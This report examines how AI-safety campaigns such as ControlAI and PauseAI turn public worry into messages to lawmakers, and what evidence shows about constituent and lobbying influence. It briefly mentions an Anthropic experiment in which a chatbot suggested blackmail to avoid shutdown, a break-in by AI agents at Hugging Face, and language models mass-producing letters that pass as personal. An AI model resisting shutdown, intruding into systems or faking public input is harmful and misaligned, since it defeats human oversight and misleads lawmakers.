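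Engagious had also made other changes to the script, such as acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing a warning that AI was making people dumber with one that it was dehumanizing them. Because each round had different participants and the scripts weren't randomly assigned, the improvement can't be credited to the Hugging Face story alone. However, the first result fits what happened in September, when insiders' warnings seem to have raised concern on the left but not on the right.

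Campaigners are also trying messengers who don't run AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a San Francisco Bay Area gathering where a panel including Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, discussed how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. No trial seems to have compared social media influencers with scientists or executives.

Engagious recommends a sequence of messages that draws on both sides of the dispute. It begins with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then covers the Hugging Face incident, and only then raises catastrophe. It ends with specific rules, which conservatives accepted more readily than "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that American rules wouldn't bind China, though most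 of them supported a binding international agreement.

The sequence covers what the government should do but not what listeners can do. In the health experiments, telling people that an action works roughly doubled the effect of a frightening message. The AI message tests seem to have left this out, so the obvious next test would be to add a request to call a representative, with evidence that such calls work.

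## How do campaigns turn concern into messages to lawmakers?

An American who hears about superintelligence in a YouTube video can visit ControlAI's website and send a message to Congress in a couple of minutes, without knowing who represents them or what to say. By mid-2026, people had used ControlAI's tools to send more than 195,000 messages to lawmakers. Far fewer people wrote, because most of them probably sent several messages.

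### From a video to a sent message

ControlAI's *How You Can Help* says its tool for contacting lawmakers takes one to three minutes. Visitors select their location and choose between an email, a letter and a phone call. The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* is a similar form where people enter their address, choose which offices to contact and tick the issues that matter most to them. The form finds their representatives and drafts an email about those issues, which they can edit before the center sends it. The center then sends them updates on how to stay involved.

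Each step could strengthen a different belief:

| Step | What the person gets | Belief it could strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Video or newsletter | An account of the danger and a remedy, such as a ban on superintelligence | Response efficacy |
| Address lookup | The names of their own representatives | Internal efficacy |
| Drafted message | Something to say | Internal efficacy |
| Editing and sending | A message they can put in their own words | Internal efficacy |
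| Totals and lists of supporters | Signs that other people write and that lawmakers respond | Collective and external efficacy |
| Reply from the office | Proof that the message arrived | External efficacy, if the reply is a good one |
| Follow-up request | Another task, or a local group to join | Collective efficacy |

The middle steps make up most of the design and address whether people feel able to write. In the health experiments, telling people they could carry out an action didn't seem to help. This is weak evidence against the forms, because they make the task easier instead of just describing it as easy. But a form that saves ten minutes won't do much for someone who thinks senators never listen.

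ControlAI tries to answer that doubt by telling visitors that every call, email and letter "makes a massive difference", which is hard to believe of a single email. Its newer homepage, *Superintelligent AI*, is more persuasive. There, ControlAI names some of the more than 125 UK lawmakers who support the campaign and says they do so "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". The messages may have played only a small part, since lgonza credits the emails alone with only about 5 to 10 of the signatures.

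*Contact your Legislators* describes a form from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter for a pause, that forwards any reply from a lawmaker to the person who wrote. A generic reply could also backfire, because someone who already suspects that nobody listens may not write again.

Other campaigns ask supporters to do more. In the week the Hugging Face break-in became public, PauseAI's *Write to your representative* asked supporters to find their representative and write a short personal email, which it said would take five minutes. Microcommit, which both ControlAI and PauseAI's *Get Involved* recommend, offers people a new task of under five minutes every week. A weekly habit may be harder to create, since fear appeals about health worked better for one-off actions than for repeated ones.

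### How many people have written?

In the last detailed count, which covers December 2024 to January 2026, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, reported in a post that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had used the group's tools to send more than 160,000 messages (Andrea, 2026).

That is about 5.3 messages per person. Americans have two senators and one representative, so someone who writes to all of them sends three messages, or six if they do so twice. A small group of enthusiasts may also have raised the average. If 24,000 people had sent three messages each, the other 6,000 would have sent about 15 each.

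The campaign's 30,000 participants amount to few people in any one congressional district. Even if all of them were American and spread evenly across House districts, each district would have had about 69 over 14 months. Roughly one adult in 10,000 across both countries has used the campaign's tools, while 18% of Americans in YouGov's April 2026 survey were very concerned about AI ending the human race.

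According to lgonza, ControlAI's mailing list had more than 200,000 subscribers by May 2026, about a quarter of them British, and the British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails. That is about 0.2 emails per British subscriber, compared with roughly one message per American subscriber. The gap may overstate how much keener Americans are, because a Briton has only one MP to write to, while an American in any state has three members of Congress. The British figure may also leave out letters and calls.

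ControlAI's latest total, published on a page about its American work, is 195,000 messages. The page doesn't include the number of people who sent them. At 5.3 messages each, there would be about 37,000 senders, but if most of the newer messages came from people who had written before, the number of senders may hardly have grown. On its newer homepage, ControlAI says only that it helps "tens of thousands" of people contact their representatives.

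ControlAI doesn't seem to have published a total since Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, so it is unclear how many people wrote to lawmakers because of the warnings. Two other campaigns give a rough idea. One began two days after the resignation, when a user of Resistbot, a service that delivers people's letters to officials, wrote *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, an open letter to Congress that quoted Coxon. Resistbot counted 233 signers at first and 1,577 later, far fewer than the more than 70 million views that Coxon's post had already received, according to the letter.

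The Care2 petition *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent* collected 29,455 signatures in under three months, almost as many people as ControlAI's tools had attracted in 14 months. But the petition goes to three senators, from Texas, Minnesota and South Dakota, and most of the signers are presumably not their constituents.

### Paying for an audience

ControlAI reaches far more people through other creators' videos than through its own. The videos on its YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and the first months of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A single paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. By January 2026, the group had worked on 14 videos with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers between them.

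Established creators have an advantage, since hardly anyone searches for "AI extinction" but millions of people watch whatever SciShow puts out. The title of one sponsored video, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", pairs a severe threat with an easy remedy, which is roughly the combination that should work under Witte's model. Other groups are paying for videos too, including the Future of Life Institute, which has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

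No one seems to have published how many viewers went on to write to a lawmaker, but the available totals give a rough upper limit. The two most-watched sponsored videos that the newspaper mentions had 3.4 million views combined. If all 30,000 people who used ControlAI's tools had come from those two videos, that would be about one person for every 113 views. The real rate is probably lower, because there were at least a dozen other videos and some people came from newsletters or friends.

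A rate below 1% could still be worth the money, depending on what the videos cost, which ControlAI hasn't said, and how many of the people they prompt to write stay involved. Mailing-list subscribers look far more active. If everyone who wrote was also on the list, about 15% of subscribers have written to lawmakers. But some may have joined the list because they used the tool, in which case the list didn't lead them to write.

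A video can also attract a large audience for reasons that don't help the campaign. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said that one of his videos flopped at first. It was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. After he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's research paper, the video got 10 million views. The more frightening title drew more viewers, but in the climate experiment described earlier, a gloomy message made people share more and do less of a tedious task.

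Campaigns could cheaply measure how many messages each video generates by giving it its own link to the form. They could also test different versions of the form by showing them to visitors at random, such as versions with and without an example of a lawmaker who changed position after hearing from constituents. ControlAI may already have some of these figures.

### Calls, meetings and local groups

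PauseAI US, a separate organization from PauseAI, focuses on more demanding requests. It has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted over 5,000 calls and emails. ControlAI's total is nearly 40 times as large, but the gap is better evidence of the groups' different tools and audiences than of how persuasive each group is.

In an appeal for $10,000 to buy better software, PauseAI US said its own system was losing callers. Volunteers had to talk people through several steps, and callers reported their calls on a separate form. Some people dropped out partway, and others called without being counted. PauseAI US argued that "lower friction means more calls". It knew of over a thousand calls at the time, about 500 of them opposing preemption, meaning a federal law that would override the states' rules on AI.

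The system that PauseAI US's supporters now use is much simpler. PauseAI Phoenix's *Grassroots action workshop* invited people to a library in Tempe, Arizona, to try it together. The system phones volunteers, connects them to each of their three congressional offices in turn and gives them a suggested script. The organizers recommended calling in the evening, when calls go to voicemail, and noted that callers can re-record a message if they make a mistake.

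This should help people who are afraid that a lawmaker's staff will quiz them about AI. Calling from a room full of other people may also strengthen collective efficacy, which is hard to do with a form people fill in alone. The organizers called lobbying "a numbers game" and thought the number of calls and emails mattered more than their exact wording. PauseAI's July request, by contrast, stressed a short personal email. The two approaches conflict because personal messages take longer to write, so people will probably send fewer of them.

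Meetings take much more effort. In the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founder of PauseAI Australia recalls spending about six hours on a first email to a politician. At the resulting meeting, the politician's staffer said that frontier AI wasn't their department and that no constituent had ever raised it. The founder left "confused and demoralised". The group now shares sample emails and can send an experienced volunteer along to a first meeting.

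American campaigns offer similar help. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* prepares people with almost no experience to meet with their congressional office. *PauseCon US* advertised a 2026 conference in Washington where volunteers would train together and then meet with the offices of their own senators and representative. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a participant who became more supportive of PauseAI's approach and was impressed by local organizers who kept following up with their representatives. People who travel to Washington for a lobbying conference were already committed, so this account is weak evidence about how to recruit anyone else.

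A few people may be enough to start a local group. In *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, the founder of the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, set up to lobby local members of Congress, writes that the early results are promising and the time commitment is minimal, but that this is only one case. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes an organizer who ran the chapter mostly alone a year earlier and now has a team, with volunteers starting their own groups around the country.

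### Do easy actions lead to harder ones?

Campaigns hope that people who start with a form will go on to do more. ControlAI's *How to Help* offers a call with ControlAI staff to anyone who has contacted more than five public officials. ControlAI also invites supporters to join local Citizens Chapters.

Psychologists have some evidence that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californians to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front yards. When this was the first request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Later studies found much smaller effects on average.

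An easy action can also leave people feeling that they have done their part. In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza found that people who gave a cause token support in private were more willing to help it later, while people who did so in public were generally no more willing than those who had done nothing. One explanation is that their public support had already made them look good.

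If that applies to AI, sending an email is a promising first step because it is private. The Center for AI Safety's invitation to post about the email afterwards might discourage the sender from doing more, although it might also bring in their friends. But the experiments involved charities and small favors, and emailing a senator about extinction may feel different.

PauseAI's organizers are skeptical of relying on small actions. In the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, they argue that people who only occasionally get "activated" don't show politicians much commitment. They also think such people lose momentum when they feel a campaign is using them for favors instead of letting them help build it.

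In a counterexample from the same discussion, a single letter from a volunteer in Tasmania led an MP to offer a meeting, and the volunteer asked an organizer to go instead. The letter was useful even though the volunteer never took the harder step of meeting the MP. A campaign may need only a few people willing to meet politicians if many others write to them.

ControlAI's average of 5.3 messages suggests that at least some people return to the tool, but it doesn't show whether they move on to harder tasks. To test whether they do, a campaign could randomly split newcomers into two groups, invite one straight to a local meeting and give the other the form first, then compare attendance. If fewer people came after using the form, easy actions would be replacing harder ones.

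### Is the pressure manufactured?

David Sacks, a former White House AI official who has started a super PAC on AI, blames negative feelings about the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and others accuse the AI safety movement of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic, which received early investment from some of the movement's biggest donors. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that those donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, mostly on research and elite institutions rather than videos.

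Miotti replies that most people haven't heard about the danger, and that many now get their information from online creators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but thinks many of them are "too cozy" with those companies. Hank Green, whose channel took ControlAI's money, says he wants viewers to hear a range of views, though he himself leans toward thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

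Paid videos can't have created the fear. YouGov found 46% of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race in April 2023, more than a year and a half before ControlAI began its outreach to lawmakers. The movement may still have contributed to that figure through the Future of Life Institute's open letter. But when an argument worries people, their worry is real even if someone paid to spread the argument.

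A stronger version of the charge is that campaigns make public pressure look larger or more spontaneous than it is. In the worst cases, the supposed senders never wrote at all. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments US regulators had received on internet rules in 2017 were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for millions of them. There is no sign of similar fakery in the AI campaigns, whose tools depend on people choosing to send a message.

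However, campaigns often write the messages themselves. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives callers a script supporting a bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models. The website, which helps Americans call Congress on many issues, credits ControlAI with the content. But callers who follow the script identify themselves only by name and location, so the person who answers the phone may not know that ControlAI was involved. The Center for AI Safety's form also supplies a casual post that people can share as their own and that calls the process "honestly way easier than I expected".

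A caller who uses a script can still be sincere, and unions, churches and companies have long handed out scripts too. But an office learns less from a hundred identical emails than from a hundred people who each decided to write and found their own words. Campaigns could answer much of the criticism by always publishing the number of people next to the number of messages. ControlAI did that in its report covering the period to January 2026, but not when it announced the 195,000 figure.

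## Does hearing from constituents change what lawmakers do?

In experiments in two American states, a few emails or phone calls from constituents made lawmakers more likely to vote the way the constituents asked. Both experiments concerned bills that got little publicity, and no one seems to have run a similar experiment in Congress or on AI. The closest evidence on AI comes from Britain, where ControlAI got far more politicians' signatures through private briefings than through constituents' emails.

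### Emails in New Hampshire, calls in Michigan

Researchers can't tell from an ordinary campaign whether messages work, because campaigners choose whom to contact. If they write mostly to lawmakers who are already inclined to agree with them, the messages will look effective even if they have no effect. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University avoided this problem by choosing at random which lawmakers would be contacted.

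For *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's email software sent supporters' messages to only one group (Magee 2020, *Experiments in Advocacy*). Those legislators got about three emails each, according to *Exploiting Information Power*, a textbook chapter on lobbying. The emails apparently raised support by about 20 percentage points on two key votes but made no difference to procedural votes.

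In 2011 Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment on Michigan's 148 state legislators, using a bill that required schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned voters, briefly described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator on the spot. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each legislator in the experimental groups and none to the rest. According to Bergan (2015), legislators in the groups that got calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

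Many of the callers had probably never heard of the bill before someone phoned them about it, but their calls still influenced legislators. This is encouraging for AI campaigns that give people a script, although the legislators may not have known how the calls came about.

Legislators assigned 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those assigned 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear so little about most bills that a handful of calls is enough. But each group was small, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

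The main estimates are also imprecise. If Bergan split the New Hampshire legislators evenly and about half would have supported the coalition anyway, a plain comparison of the groups would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the real effect could have been anywhere from 2 to 38 points. The Michigan researchers adjusted for party and voting record, which helps, but a single vote on a single bill is still limited evidence.

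A later experiment gives the idea some support. Yan (2020) found some evidence that phone calls from constituents made state legislators more likely to support an interest group's bill, but calls from the group's own staff did not, according to *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023).

### Do lawmakers know what voters want?

A few calls might change a vote partly because legislators often don't know what their constituents think. In the summer of 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion, according to Butler and Nickerson's 2011 paper. Presumably, at least some of the others voted against local opinion because they didn't know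 what it was, rather than because they didn't care.

A reanalysis suggested that the effect was nearly twice as large, because legislators who got the results had passed them on to colleagues. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2016) corrected a coding error in that reanalysis and concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that secondhand information had changed anyone's vote. The original finding doesn't depend on legislators having shared the results.

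Getting lawmakers to look at polls may be difficult. *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020) reports two experiments that offered officials accurate figures on their constituents' views. According to a summary by PoliSciData, only 11% of those invited looked at the figures in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked were no better at judging local opinion afterwards.

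National polls showing support for AI safety rules may have little effect on lawmakers by themselves. Most members of Congress have probably never seen poll results on the issue for their own district, and many wouldn't open an email containing them. A phone call at least gets a staff member's brief attention.

### Personal letters, form letters and letters written by AI

A politician learns more from a letter that takes some effort to write. Suppose 1,000 people in a district support an AI bill, but only 50 care enough for it to affect their vote. If writing takes half an hour, perhaps only those 50 will write, and the representative learns roughly how many votes are at stake. If an online form takes ten seconds, 400 people may use it, and the representative can't tell which 50 of them will vote based on the bill.

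Congressional staff say much the same. The essay *Writing Your Representatives* summarizes a 2011 survey of senior staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with congressional offices. Staff said that visits from constituents had the most influence, followed by individual messages, then lobbyists, then form messages, though most still gave form messages "some influence". Letters, emails and phone calls had similar influence, with calls slightly behind. In another survey, about 70% of offices indicated that fewer than 50 personal messages could be enough for an undecided member to consider doing what the writers asked.

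Politicians' staff have an obvious reason to say that voters matter more than lobbyists. The essay cites lobbyists who said the opposite, but they have a motive too. The staff's ranking of personal messages above form messages seems more reliable, because they gain nothing by preferring one kind of message to the other.

Form messages may even make legislators less responsive. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a survey of state legislators, found that the number of messages had no effect on how they responded to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. It argues that sending email has become so easy that legislators now look at whether they trust the source. In New Hampshire, three emails apparently once moved votes, but Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* suggests that opinions people register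 online before a hearing may have little impact. The group's staff had heard legislators say that their colleagues ignore these opinions.

This is hard to reconcile with Bergan's experiment, in which many of the emails were probably form messages too. Three emails may have stood out in a legislator's inbox in the 2000s but might not today. Or legislators may be influenced by form messages even though they say they ignore them. Unlike a survey, a new experiment could rule that out.

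Language models make the problem worse, because they can turn one form letter into a thousand that look personal. Faking individual letters used to take a lot of work. *Exploiting Information Power* quotes a lobbyist for hire whose staff wrote letters for people they had reached by phone, using kitten-themed notepaper if the supposed author was an elderly woman. In 2023 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner reported sending about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. Legislators were only about two percentage points less likely to answer the model's emails than those written by people. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that legislators largely can't tell the difference.

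A reply doesn't mean that the email influenced anyone, and the language model was primitive by 2026 standards. Offices have probably become more suspicious since then. If they assume that any well-written letter might come from a machine, sincere writers will lose influence too. Schiff and colleagues planned a survey experiment on whether learning about AI-written mail makes people think there is no point in writing themselves.

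Offices can still phone some of the people who wrote and ask them about the issue, and *Exploiting Information Power* reports that congressional offices often do this. Visits are also much harder to fake than letters. AI-written mail therefore seems likely to help groups whose members will visit in person and to hurt campaigns that rely mostly on the number of messages sent.

### From a state legislature to Congress

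A New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people, so three emails amount to about one for every thousand constituents. The same rate in a US House district, which has about 760,000 people, would be 760 emails. A Michigan state representative has about 90,000 constituents, so 22 calls to one are equivalent to about 180 calls to a member of Congress. In 14 months, ControlAI's tools had reached at most about 69 people per House district.

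Congressional offices also receive more messages. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a member typically received 1,000 to 1,500 a week in 2013 and perhaps 3,000 more recently. At the more recent rate, 180 calls over two weeks would be about 3% of the total. An office could easily miss them if callers raised AI in general, but would be more likely to notice if they all named the same bill.

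The essay also estimates how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote. It conservatively reduces the effects from the two experiments, uses congressional records to estimate how often a small shift would have changed a result, and scales up for population. The median estimate is 17,000 messages for Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million for Congress, where the plausible range is 810,000 to 17 million.

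By that estimate, ControlAI's 195,000 messages would have had roughly a 9% chance of changing one vote if they had all gone to Congress about the same bill. But some went to British politicians, and many expressed general concern about superintelligence. The model also assumes that each message adds a little more influence, although in Michigan the number of calls didn't seem to matter. If the first few messages have most of the influence, a campaign would do better to get 20 people to write in every district than 2,000 in a few.

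There are better reasons than arithmetic to expect smaller effects in Congress. Bergan warns that the Michigan bill was obscure and the parties had no clear positions on it, and that constituents would presumably have less influence on publicized, polarizing issues. AI is no longer obscure, and companies with a great deal of money at stake are lobbying on it. The experiments also measured votes, and most bills in Congress never get one, because the majority's leaders decide what comes to the floor. A member won over by constituents can still add their name to a bill, but usually can't make the House vote on it.

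When a bill comes to a vote, a small shift can decide the outcome. In 2006, New Hampshire's house passed a smoking ban by 189 to 156, so the ban would have failed if 17 supporters had switched sides. The state senate then rejected it by one vote, according to The Dartmouth's *N.H. smoking ban fails by single vote* (2006).

The experiments apply most naturally to state AI laws. States such as California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, and their legislators hear from fewer people than members of Congress do. The essay's median estimates put the cost of changing one outcome at about $3.1 million in California and $58 million in Congress, including the value of volunteers' time. A state law can require safety tests from any company that wants to do business in the state, but it can't stop a company from building superintelligence somewhere else.

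Replies from lawmakers are a poor measure of a campaign's success. Christian Grose and colleagues sent all 100 US senators letters from constituents for and against immigration, several weeks apart. According to Magee, senators were nearly twice as likely to mention a pro-immigration action they had taken when answering the letter that favored immigration as when answering the one that opposed it. A senator who tells one constituent that they take AI risk seriously may tell another, who wants faster AI development, how much they value innovation.

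### Do lobbyists do any better?

Constituents may have only modest influence, but experiments provide little evidence that professional lobbyists have much more. In four experiments in two state legislatures, Camp and colleagues had lobbyists give randomly chosen legislators information about pending bills, then checked whether those legislators publicly supported the bills.

In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature met with lawmakers about bills to help veterans. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on and 16.3% of the bills in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefing, legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. The mix of bills explained some of that gap, and adjusting for it reduced the staff member's estimated effect to four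 percentage points.

In the other three experiments, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent information by email, and in one case also by post, and asked legislators to tweet their support. Hardly any legislators did, whether or not they had received the information.

These results fit the idea that legislators listen to people they trust to be neutral. But the lobbyists made contact only once or twice and offered only facts. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that lobbyists usually value long relationships, which a short experiment can't capture. Camp and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which lobbying a legislator's staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building.

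Campaign donations do seem to buy access to congressional officials. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its local members. All of these members were campaign donors, but the researchers chose at random whether the request called them donors or just constituents. According to Magee, senior officials made themselves available three to four times more often when they knew they would be meeting donors. The experiment didn't measure whether the meetings changed any votes, but it still gives people who can't afford to donate some reason to think that Congress listens more to donors.

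### How ControlAI won its signatures

ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it began contacting British politicians in December 2024. By May 5, 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split about equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

The figures come from lgonza and a co-author, who disclose that some ControlAI staff helped found their volunteer community. ControlAI also supplied much of their data and commented on a draft.

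The statement is milder than ControlAI's own position. It notes that scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it has promised. A politician could sign it without expecting extinction or wanting to ban superintelligence. Signing it was still a stronger public commitment than politicians usually make about AI.

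Most of the effort went into private briefings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), a ControlAI adviser describes sessions of about 45 minutes, many of them arranged through unsolicited messages to politicians. The adviser estimated that 80% to 85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staff member said that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good. A politician was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous.

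By May 2025, about one in three of the politicians ControlAI had briefed supported the campaign. A year later, the reported rate was 48.5%. The later figure covers only politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before their meeting and leaves out anyone who signed without a meeting, so the two rates may not be comparable. The advisers may also have become better at briefing, or politicians may have become more receptive.

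Politicians who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, so the 48.5% doesn't measure the effect of a briefing on a typical politician. Still, nearly half of those briefed signed something they hadn't supported before, and few would have done so in the same month without being asked.

Constituents' emails produced far fewer signatures than the briefings did. lgonza credits British subscribers' 10,000 emails with 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The briefings produced about one signature for every two previously uncommitted politicians.

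The comparison looks much closer in hours. If an email takes one to three minutes, each signature took supporters between 17 and 100 hours. About three staff members worked on British politicians for 16 months, or roughly 7,700 hours. That is about 65 hours for each of the remaining signatures. It is that high because finding, chasing and briefing politicians takes much longer than the meetings do. ControlAI doesn't pay for supporters' time, though it presumably spent money attracting them to its mailing list.

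The emails may also have helped the briefings. An MP who has received ten emails about superintelligence has more reason to accept a meeting, but any signature that followed would be credited to the briefing. García Martínez says politicians are more likely to engage with an issue when they see that their constituents care about it, and brings polls and newspaper articles to meetings for that reason. Without a comparison group of MPs whose constituents didn't write, nobody can tell how many signatures the emails produced.

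#### Was it fast?

lgonza calls ControlAI's outreach one of the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British history, after comparing it with eight others. Five campaigns that asked national politicians for some kind of endorsement are the easiest to compare.

| Campaign | What it asked politicians to do | Who did | Time | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement for binding AI rules | 125 members of UK and devolved legislatures | 16 months | 94 |
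| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 45 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Join a group with broad environmental principles | 130 or more Conservative MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 |

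ControlAI's pace is impressive for three people with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject. But only about 46 of its supporters were MPs, a rate of about 35 a year, while the People's Pledge won the support of 87 MPs in about 12 months. The People's Pledge had advantages, including a sympathetic press and polls showing 61% support before it began.

The Big Ask climate campaign is the best evidence that letters from the public can work at a national level. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, or about 310 per MP, compared with about 15 emails per MP for ControlAI. A climate bill was on the government's agenda 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. The campaign also had more than 100 allied organizations, a rock star and a public that broadly accepted climate change, so the letters alone don't explain the result. Still, the limited results of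 ControlAI's 10,000 emails don't show what 200,000 would achieve.

#### From signatures to law

Signing a statement is much easier than changing the law, and by May 2026 the campaign had not led to a new law in Britain. The House of Lords had discussed superintelligence and extinction risk in two debates, and a committee had approved another debate for MPs. These debates put arguments on the record and require a minister to answer, but they don't bind the government.

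The most concrete result was NC12, an amendment that MPs proposed to the government's cybersecurity bill on March 18, 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru backed it. The amendment would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or large numbers of lives. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligent AI.

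The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment in early May. British governments usually have the votes to defeat amendments they dislike, so the amendment's chances depended mainly on ministers, who met the AI industry far more often than the industry's critics. ControlAI had documented roughly one meeting with a minister. It had concentrated on backbenchers, who are easier to meet but can rarely pass anything without the government's support.

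### Congress after the September warnings

Dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action by September 11, the Friday after Jacob Coxon resigned (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Most were Democrats. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan committee on it.

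The strongest proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Casar's AI plan a month earlier had been about jobs. Either the warnings had changed his priorities, or he already saw both job losses and superintelligence as dangers and the warnings made it easier to talk about superintelligence, the larger one.

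Republicans were more divided. Nathaniel Moran of Texas had introduced a bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. After the warnings, Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for careful, deliberate policymaking. Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers. Many Democrats talked instead about what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority.

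Some Democrats weren't persuaded either. One senior committee member, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who bring extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The member still supported a special AI committee, because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject. Constituents who open a call with extinction may meet similar doubt in some offices, though the British briefings suggest that many politicians will listen if the caller starts with what the scientists and company heads have said.

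#### Insiders, lobbyists or constituents?

The insiders' warnings are the best explanation for the timing. Dozens of members spoke up within three days, which is too fast for most letter-writing campaigns. The Resistbot letter that quoted Coxon, for instance, began only the day before Solender's report.

But earlier resignations had no such effect, so a warning from an insider isn't enough by itself. This one came two months before an election and a few weeks after details emerged of a real break-in by AI agents. It also reached an enormous audience, and politicians can respond to voters before any of them write. A representative who sees that millions of people have read the same alarming post can expect questions about it at the next town hall. Public opinion may therefore have influenced lawmakers a good deal that week, even if constituents' messages didn't.

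Lobbying may help explain what the members proposed. Lieu had signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in 2023, and the kill-switch bill already existed when Coxon resigned. ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices in about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee. If the members who spoke up in September were disproportionately those whose offices had heard from ControlAI or PauseAI US, that would be some evidence that lobbying influenced them. It wouldn't be proof, because campaigners get more meetings with politicians who are already interested.

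These influences also depend on one another. ControlAI's advisers open their briefings with the extinction statement and its famous signatories, because a warning carries more weight coming from Geoffrey Hinton than from a young policy adviser. The lobbyists would have had a much harder time making their case if scientists and company employees hadn't spoken out. Sympathetic members who heard those warnings might still have had nothing to propose without the lobbyists.

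Getting a law passed probably takes different arguments from those that alarm people. In a study described in *Exploiting Information Power*, the sociologist Paul Burstein followed 60 randomly chosen policy proposals from Congress in 1989 and 1990 and analyzed the testimony at hearings on them. Proposals were more likely to become law when supporters argued that they would work. Arguments that the problem was important made no apparent difference. Opponents rarely disputed its importance and mostly argued that the solution wouldn't work. This is only a correlation, and proposals that get a hearing have usually been judged important enough to consider already. Even so, members of Congress who accept that AI could kill everyone may vote against a bill if they think China would ignore it or companies would find a way around it.

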